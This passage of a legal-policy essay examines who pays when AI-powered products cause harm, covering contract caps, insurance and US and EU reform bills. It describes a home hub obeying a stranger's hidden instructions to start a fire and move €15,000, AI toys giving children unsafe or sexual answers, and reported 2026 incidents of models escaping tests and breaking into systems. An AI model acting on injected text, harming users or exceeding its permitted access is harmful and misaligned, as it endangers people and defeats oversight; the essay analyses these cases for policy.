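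The cap also protects the integrator. If the resident sues the developer first, the developer pays €385,000 and can recover only €20,000 of the integrator's €231,000 share. The uncapped indemnity can reverse that result, because the hub passed the stranger's message to the model and the developer could argue that the resident's claim relates to material its customer sent.

| Contract between the companies | Whom the resident sues | Integrator finally pays | Developer finally pays |
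|---|---|---|---|
| No terms on the subject | Either | €231,000 | €154,000 |
| Mutual cap of €20,000 | Integrator | €365,000 | €20,000 |
| Mutual cap of €20,000 | Developer | €20,000 | €365,000 |
| Mutual cap, plus an uncapped indemnity for claims about inputs | Developer | €385,000 | €0 |

The integrator would dispute the last row. Anthropic's indemnity, for instance, doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, and the integrator could argue that supplying a defective component is such a violation. The developer could dispute the second row by arguing that money paid to an injured outsider is an indirect loss, for which it owes nothing.

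An arbitrator would probably decide these points, not the court that heard the resident's case, because Anthropic's European customers must take disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. The court might find the model defective and the arbitrator might disagree, in which case the integrator would pay for the defect and couldn't recover the money from anyone else.

The cap also doesn't rise with the amount of harm. If the hubs caused ten such fires in a year, the developer's share would be €1.54m and the cap would still be €20,000. Under that contract, the developer's liability to the integrator gives it little financial reason to prevent fires. Its remaining reasons are the risk that residents will sue it directly, its reputation and the customers it could lose.

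### Which caps fail in court

The resident never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't bind them. Between companies a cap usually holds, but courts refuse to enforce some.

German courts are unusually strict about standard terms, even between businesses. A company can't use them to exclude liability for gross negligence, or to cap its liability for breaching a central duty below the damage it could typically foresee. A cap of one year's fees looks hard to enforce under these rules. But Anthropic's terms are governed by Irish law for European customers, and Irish law leaves businesses fairly free to limit their liability for services. A German integrator that accepts the terms would probably lose the protection of the German rules.

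California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and it doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's supreme court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful harm. The ruling would help an integrator only if the developer had harmed it on purpose.

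The English ban on excluding liability for negligently caused death or injury may not help an integrator whose contract makes it bear the loss, because the Court of Appeal read the ban narrowly in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987). A firm had hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's mistakes. The man's widow won damages from the hire firm, and the court let the firm recover them from the customer because the ban protects victims, not businesses arguing over who should pay them.

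### The teddy bear and its supplier

Contracts can also prevent harm, since a developer can cut off an integrator that breaks the rules. The best-documented attempt involves FoloToy's bear Kumma. PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that the bear told testers where to find knives, pills and plastic bags when it ran on GPT-4o, and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it ran on a Mistral model. The bear usually deflected questions about sex in short conversations, but its safeguards broke down in longer ones.

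Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI why it let other companies build children's products on its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and said that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors for violations. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after the report came out in November 2025.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to AFP, FoloToy's website said the bear had moved to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. Later that month the site was offering GPT-5.1. When PIRG asked OpenAI for a report in March 2026, OpenAI answered that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using a model whose weights OpenAI has published, which OpenAI can't cut off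 by suspending an account.

In February 2026 two US senators asked FoloToy why its safeguards had failed and how it adapts the models for children. FoloToy had told them that it works with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and the senators asked whether that company had ever tested an AI product (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, and this time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The suspension, the bad publicity, the senators' letters and a newer model may all have contributed to the improvement, and the tests can't separate their effects. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second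 year running, although its maker had promised a rigorous review after the first.

The case shows how much this kind of enforcement depends on outsiders. OpenAI acted after a consumer group bought the toy and published what it said. Google's ban on products for minors has the same weakness, as PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were advertised as using Gemini. The terms also let a developer cut off an integrator but don't require it to, and families can't enforce them.

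Anthropic's terms exclude any liability for what a customer loses when Anthropic suspends the customer's access. If an integrator's product were a hub that controlled heating and locks, a suspension could suddenly leave households without those functions, and the integrator would still owe them everything the law requires.

Retailers may be better placed to police toys, because they see the finished product and its advertised age range. In November 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. Amazon now says that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella reports that some toys still got through, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, and that Amazon hasn't explained how it will decide on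 approvals.

### Insurance can pass the incentive on or block it

An integrator with liability insurance doesn't pay most claims itself, so the law influences its behaviour mainly through the premium. The security measure described earlier costs €2m and cuts expected harm from €5m to €1m. Suppose every victim recovers in full and the insurer pays every claim. If the insurer charges €5m whatever the integrator does, the measure saves the integrator nothing. If the insurer checks that the measure is in place and lowers the premium to €1m, the integrator saves €2m after paying for the measure.

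Insurers often make the customer pay part of each claim for this reason. If the integrator had to pay 20% of every claim, the measure would save it €0.8m directly, and a premium cut of €1.2m would be enough to break even.

That requires an insurer that can tell a secure product from an insecure one. For ordinary computer security, insurers have learned to ask for specific measures, such as a second login step after the password. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because its customer, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly stated that it used this protection, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Insurers have a harder time naming such a measure for AI models, because no simple one stops a model from following instructions hidden in text.

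### Exclusions for generative AI

Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third is for policies that cover only products.

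An integrator whose policy contained the broadest exclusion would probably have to pay the hub claim itself. It could argue that a heating element caused the fire, but a generative model issued the command, and American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. Even without an exclusion, the standard American policy wouldn't cover all of the €400,000. It covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data, and the stolen €15,000 isn't property damage either.

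W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Such filings show what insurers may do, but they are little evidence of how many customers have lost cover.

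Insurers worry less about a single large claim than about many at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses. In the hub example, if an attacker sent a hidden message to all 100,000 hubs on one night, the message would work on 4,000 of them at the rates assumed earlier. The resulting 100 fires would cost €40m, or 50 times the harm in an ordinary year. An insurer that covered several integrators using the same model in their products could face all of their claims together.

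An insurance exclusion restores the integrator's incentive to prevent losses, because it bears them itself. That works for a company the size of Amazon, but a toymaker with few assets can't pay, and the family of a child harmed by its toy can't collect from the insurer either.

### Policies written for AI

Other insurers cover the risks that these exclusions remove. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in the insurer's initial assessment. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would suit an integrator whose supplier changes the model, but it wouldn't help one whose product was dangerous from the start and got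 no worse.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, tests AI agents against a standard it wrote and offers cover of up to $50m. If better test results lower the premium, the insurance gives the insured company a financial reason to make its agents safer. Policies like these mainly cover businesses against costly mistakes by their chatbots and agents, so a maker of household devices would need to check that injuries and fires are included.

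European insurers don't yet have any claims under the new product liability rules to work from. According to Nicolas, Germany's new act may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover, and brokers should review their clients' policies now. Brokers earn money from that advice, but there are good reasons for it. The rules add lost data and psychological injury to what victims can claim, and an older policy may cover neither. People whose injuries appear late can sometimes claim up to 25 years after the sale. Germany's old act capped a maker's total liability for injuries from one defect at €85m. The directive doesn't allow such caps, so insurers can no longer treat that figure as the worst case.

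Neither the old directive nor the new one requires manufacturers to buy insurance.

### When the integrator can't pay or can't be reached

Insurance matters most to a victim when the integrator is insolvent. In Britain, a 2010 act lets someone injured by an insolvent company claim directly from its insurer. The insurer can rely on the same limits and exclusions as it could against the company, so a generative-AI exclusion could defeat the resident's claim. Without insurance, the resident is an unsecured creditor. If unsecured creditors receive five cents for each euro, the resident recovers €19,250 of the €385,000.

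A liable developer in the EU would then have to pay the resident in full, and its contract with the integrator would be worth almost nothing. Even an uncapped indemnity from a toymaker with €50,000 left would bring in at most €50,000. Anthropic's standard terms don't require customers to carry insurance, but a developer that expected many such claims would have good reason to add that requirement.

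An injured person may also be unable to collect from a solvent seller. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers to a metal-cutting machine in New Jersey. The machine's maker was British, and its American distributor had gone bankrupt. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the maker in New Jersey, because it had not aimed its sales at that state. Even a successful claim may be worth little if the company keeps its money in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments.

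EU law makes importers and sometimes warehouse companies liable. Britain's 1987 act covers businesses that import a product to supply it to others, but no such business is involved when a parent orders a toy directly from a foreign website.

In the United States, whether an online marketplace is liable for a defective product sold by someone else can depend on the state. When a replacement laptop battery bought on Amazon burned Angela Bolger, its Hong Kong seller didn't appear in court, and in 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable. The Texas Supreme Court decided the opposite in 2021, after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control whose seller couldn't be found. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the court held that it wasn't a "seller" under Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

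## Which reforms are proposed, and whom would each make responsible?

Congress has never passed a general product liability law, so whether Amazon must pay a customer burned by another seller's battery depends on the state. Several members of Congress now want a national rule on who pays when AI causes harm. Most of their proposals respond to events unrelated to household products, so they fit a home hub or a talking toy unevenly.

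### What started the debate

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when nobody told the model to break in. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own.

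These incidents differ from the hub fire in almost every legally important respect. Nobody had bought the agents being tested. The developer ran the model and chose its tools, so there was no integrator or deployer to share the blame. The victims were organisations, which can't claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and the directive also gives a defence to a developer that hasn't put a product on the market. A law written for these incidents therefore doesn't have to settle the hardest question about the hub, which is how to divide the loss between the company that trained the model and the company that connected it to an oven.

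### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

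Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could both hold AI companies to account, because judge-made law adapts to new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, who is more worried about gaps, warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

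The administration's position is easier to defend for the hub than for the agents Weil warns about, which act on their own, because someone hurt by a physical product can already sue the company that sold it. The resident would still have to prove carelessness or a defect, and in a state like Florida could not recover a bankrupt company's share of the damages. The developer's share is also largely guesswork under existing law, because American courts have decided so few cases about AI suppliers.

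### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It defines AI systems as products, which would settle a point that Character.AI's lawyers disputed in Florida. Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court, usually within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

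Under the bill, a developer would be liable on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". Claimants must prove a reasonable alternative design unless the product's design is manifestly unreasonable, but it is unclear which claims this requirement covers. The clause uses the strict-liability term "unreasonably dangerous" but refers to the paragraph on careless design. If the requirement covers both kinds of claim, the strict claim is much less strict than it looks.

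Claimants would get some help proving a defect. A jury could infer one from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, and a product that breaks an applicable safety law would count as defective for the risks that law addresses.

The bill defines harm to include financial injury, so the resident could claim the full €400,000 for the hub fire, including the stolen €15,000 that most other rules exclude.

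It is much less clear who would pay, because the bill covers only developers and deployers, and the hub's integrator could be either. If the integrator is a developer, because it designed and produced the assistant, it is liable for leaving out the approval step. If it is only a deployer, which includes anyone who operates an AI system for others to use, a court must dismiss it from the case on request, as long as the model's developer is solvent and part of the lawsuit. Deployers lose this protection if they intentionally misuse or substantially modify the system, but a use that the developer intended counts as neither. As a deployer, then, the company that connected the model to the oven would owe nothing. Treating the integrator as a developer is probably the better reading, since the hub's assistant is itself an AI system, but the bill should make this explicit.

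A deployer would be liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. That rule would help victims of an untraceable toymaker, but its definition of a deployer also includes people who use AI systems at home. Read literally, the rule would let a neighbour hurt in the fire sue the resident if the hub's makers had all gone bankrupt.

The rule doesn't apply in reverse, since nothing expressly makes a solvent developer pay a bankrupt integrator's share. If both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. This wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability normally covers the whole sum. If liability is limited to that portion and the developer caused 40% of the harm, the resident whose hub's integrator has gone bankrupt would collect €160,000 of the €400,000.

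The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. The ban would probably apply to a cap of one year's fees, like the one in the earlier example that let the developer pay €20,000 instead of its full €154,000 share. The integrator would benefit only if it counts as a deployer, so it might have to argue that it is a deployer in its dispute with the developer and that it isn't one in the resident's case.

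Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Families would then not have to serve a lawsuit abroad, but they would still have to collect any damages there.

According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Durbin-Hawley bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state lawmakers. The American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who bring injury claims, supports the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). This base is unusually broad, but the bill will lose its lead sponsor in January because Durbin did not run for re-election.

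### Bills about AI agents

Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, responds directly to the 2026 incidents. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law. Before its release, Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The summary in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), suggests a stricter standard for developers, close to negligence. They would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack. A developer that publishes its models' scores on hacking tests would find it hard to deny that it knew about this ability.

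Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could prosecute, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

The bill would do little for the resident, because the hub's assistant had permission to control the oven and so didn't hack anything when it switched the oven on. The bill would matter if a stranger's message made the hub break into a neighbour's computer.

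The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports, and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A neighbour whose flat burned is clearly a third party, but the resident may not be, because they own the hub. A court would also have to decide whether "developer" means the company that trained the model, the integrator that turned it into an agent, or both.

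A third draft, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would give agents "fiduciary-like" duties to their users, similar to those of a lawyer or trustee, according to a summary from Warner's office (2026). Agents could not act against the user's directions or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, and would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They would also have to keep real-time records and give them to the user. Of all the American bills, this one best fits the €15,000 transfer, because the assistant sent the money to a stranger against its owner's wishes. The records would also show which message caused the transfer.

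### Duties enforced by officials

Other proposals would have officials check on developers before anyone is hurt. Senators were discussing a "duty of care" in September, under which the commerce secretary could ask AI companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The term comes from negligence law, but companies would answer to an official, and the talks centred on catastrophes rather than household accidents.

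Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would put a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It is one of the few of these proposals that would clearly hold a care home responsible for ignoring complaints about its hub.

Several bills would require safety measures from the developers of advanced models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Congressman Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Suddenly shutting down a hub that controls heating and locks could itself be dangerous, and a developer couldn't switch off a model whose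 weights an integrator had already downloaded. Anthropic's draft bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is at stake (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). The 100 simultaneous hub fires in the earlier example, at €40m, would fall far below the financial threshold.

A House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler could affect ordinary products more, because it would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A specific standard, such as one requiring approval before an agent acts on text from strangers, would give the resident a clear breach to cite in a lawsuit.

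None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Which would override state law?

American liability law is mostly state law, so a federal bill that overrides it could leave victims worse off even if the bill creates new duties.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Blackburn's draft would override certain state AI rules but allow states to go further, so Barnes & Thornburg doubts that it would produce the promised single set of national rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Hujber notes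 that the override covers state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on their use, laws of general application or common-law remedies.

The resident's negligence claim would therefore survive all three. A state law such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, would probably survive the Great American AI Act too, because it regulates lawsuits rather than how developers build models. This is less certain, though, because AB 316 does apply to developers.

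In exchange for the override, large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)), but these duties would not help a family with a dangerous toy.

The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatens states with the loss of federal funds over such laws, and Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz have introduced a bill to repeal it (Senator Chris Murphy's office's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). The administration also relies on existing liability law to make AI safe, and nearly all of that law is state law. These positions are consistent only if the override spares ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

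### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the new Product Liability Directive. The AI directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation.

The proposal would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presume a breach of duty if the company refused. Once the claimant had proved the company's fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that aren't high-risk, such as most home hubs, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

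The new Product Liability Directive contains similar tools, but they apply only when a defective product causes a natural person one of the types of damage it lists. The withdrawn directive would also have helped a hotel company whose rooms burned down, and a resident with a claim against a negligent care home. Its effect on a claim for the €15,000 would have varied by country, because French law generally compensates pure economic loss caused by fault, German law does so only in limited cases, and the directive would have changed neither rule.

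The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, parts of which haven't yet taken effect.

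Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, has also said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, is among those who see gaps in the law, so the split isn't purely between left and right.

Neither side's main argument is fully convincing for household products. The AI Act can lead to fines but gives injured people no right to compensation, so citing it doesn't answer the Socialists and Greens. But the new Product Liability Directive already covers a dangerous AI toy in much the same way as a dangerous phone charger. The case for a second directive is strongest for those the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a business that a developer's agents have hacked during a test.

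The table compares the main political proposals.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Who could enforce it | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American law, as the administration prefers | Whoever a state court finds careless, or whose product is defective | Mostly negligence or a reasonable alternative design | Injured people, the FTC, state attorneys general | Showing reasonable care or a reasonable design |
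| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system, or stand in for a missing developer | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Individuals, groups of individuals, attorneys general | A mere deployer can leave the case if the developer can pay |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowing recklessness for operators | Federal and state prosecutors; there is civil liability too | Installing reasonable safeguards |
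| CLAIM Act draft | Developers of agents | Liability despite reasonable care | People harmed, including third parties | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | AI developers | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | The commerce secretary | Proving that the steps were reasonable |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Anyone at fault under national law | Fault, with easier proof | Anyone harmed, including businesses | Rebutting the presumption |

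### Strict liability for model developers

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced models as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, for which American law imposes strict liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares this to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when people take care. Weil has also proposed punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. Damages beyond what a company can pay don't deter it any further, but a large award after the smaller accident could.

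The strongest objection, at least for household products, is that another company can often prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. In the earlier example, a €2m measure by the integrator cuts expected harm from €5m to €1m. If the developer alone paid for the harm, the integrator would save nothing by installing the measure. The developer would benefit from paying for it, since the measure and the remaining harm would cost €3m instead of €5m, but it would first have to notice that this one customer, among thousands, had connected its model to an oven.

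The hub fire might also fall outside the rule, because strict liability for dangerous activities covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. A zookeeper, for example, isn't strictly liable to a visitor who trips over a sleeping lion. Weil could reply that a model following a stranger's instructions against its owner's wishes is the danger he has in mind, but a court might treat the fire as an ordinary kitchen fire.

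### A minimum standard with a safe harbour

Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a three-part rule for software in 2024. The law would list features that no product should have, such as a default password shared by every unit, and hold companies liable for products that had them. Courts would judge less obvious flaws much as they judge design defects. Companies that followed good development practices would have a *safe harbour*, or protection from liability, for flaws that are hard to detect.

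The first part works very well for a hub with a shared password. Hidden instructions are harder to list because no fix removes the weakness. The list could still ban a specific combination, such as letting text from strangers control a heater without approval.

The main objection is that the safe harbour rewards a company for following a process, even if the product still hurts someone. If the hub's integrator qualified, the resident could recover nothing from it. The safe harbour could also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the required practices don't include the €2m measure, a company inside the harbour owes nothing whether or not it takes that measure. Much therefore depends on how often officials update the list of good practices.

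### Insecurity as a product defect

Fordham law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argued in 2023 that courts should apply ordinary product liability to insecure software. Claimants would have to prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. This reform needs little new legislation, and the EU has partly adopted it by telling courts to consider cybersecurity when they assess defects.

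Product liability suits the hub fire, where the resident could claim the €300,000 for injury and the €80,000 for property. But most harm from insecure software is stolen money and leaked data, which product liability traditionally excludes. Extending it to cover these losses would help millions of people, but one flaw in a popular program could then bankrupt its maker.

### Protecting users, and making companies insure

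Almost all these proposals shift responsibility towards developers. Pearson (2026) would go further and shield the end users of AI from negligence claims, because they can't understand or predict what a model will do. Shielding the resident seems fair. But if the shield also covered a care home, it would remove the home's reason to act when staff report that the hub is behaving oddly, even though the home could unplug an oven without understanding AI.

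Weil and others suggest requiring liability insurance for advanced AI, because liability rules fail when the liable company can't pay. Most places already require car owners to carry it, and the United States has required it of nuclear operators since 1957.

The effect of compulsory insurance would depend heavily on the level of cover. The integrator discussed earlier has €30m in assets and a 5% chance of causing a €100m disaster, which the €2m measure would cut to 1%. Liability alone didn't make it install the measure. If the law made it insure, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims, the measure would pay for itself with €100m of cover, because it would cut the premium from €5m to €1m. With only €30m of cover, it would cut the premium from €1.5m to €0.3m, a saving of €1.2m, which is less than the measure's €2m cost. The law would have to require more than €50m of cover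 to change the company's decision.

The practical objection to a duty to insure is that insurers may not sell the cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to build an AI insurance market in the United States. Until one exists, a duty to insure would effectively ban small companies' products. Some legislators might welcome that for a talking bear aimed at three-year-olds, but it would also keep out careful newcomers.

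The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, calls for research on combining different approaches to liability. Some approaches would make others ineffective. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if a safe harbour protected the hub's integrator from the claim, the resident would receive nothing from the integrator's insurer, even with €100m of compulsory cover.
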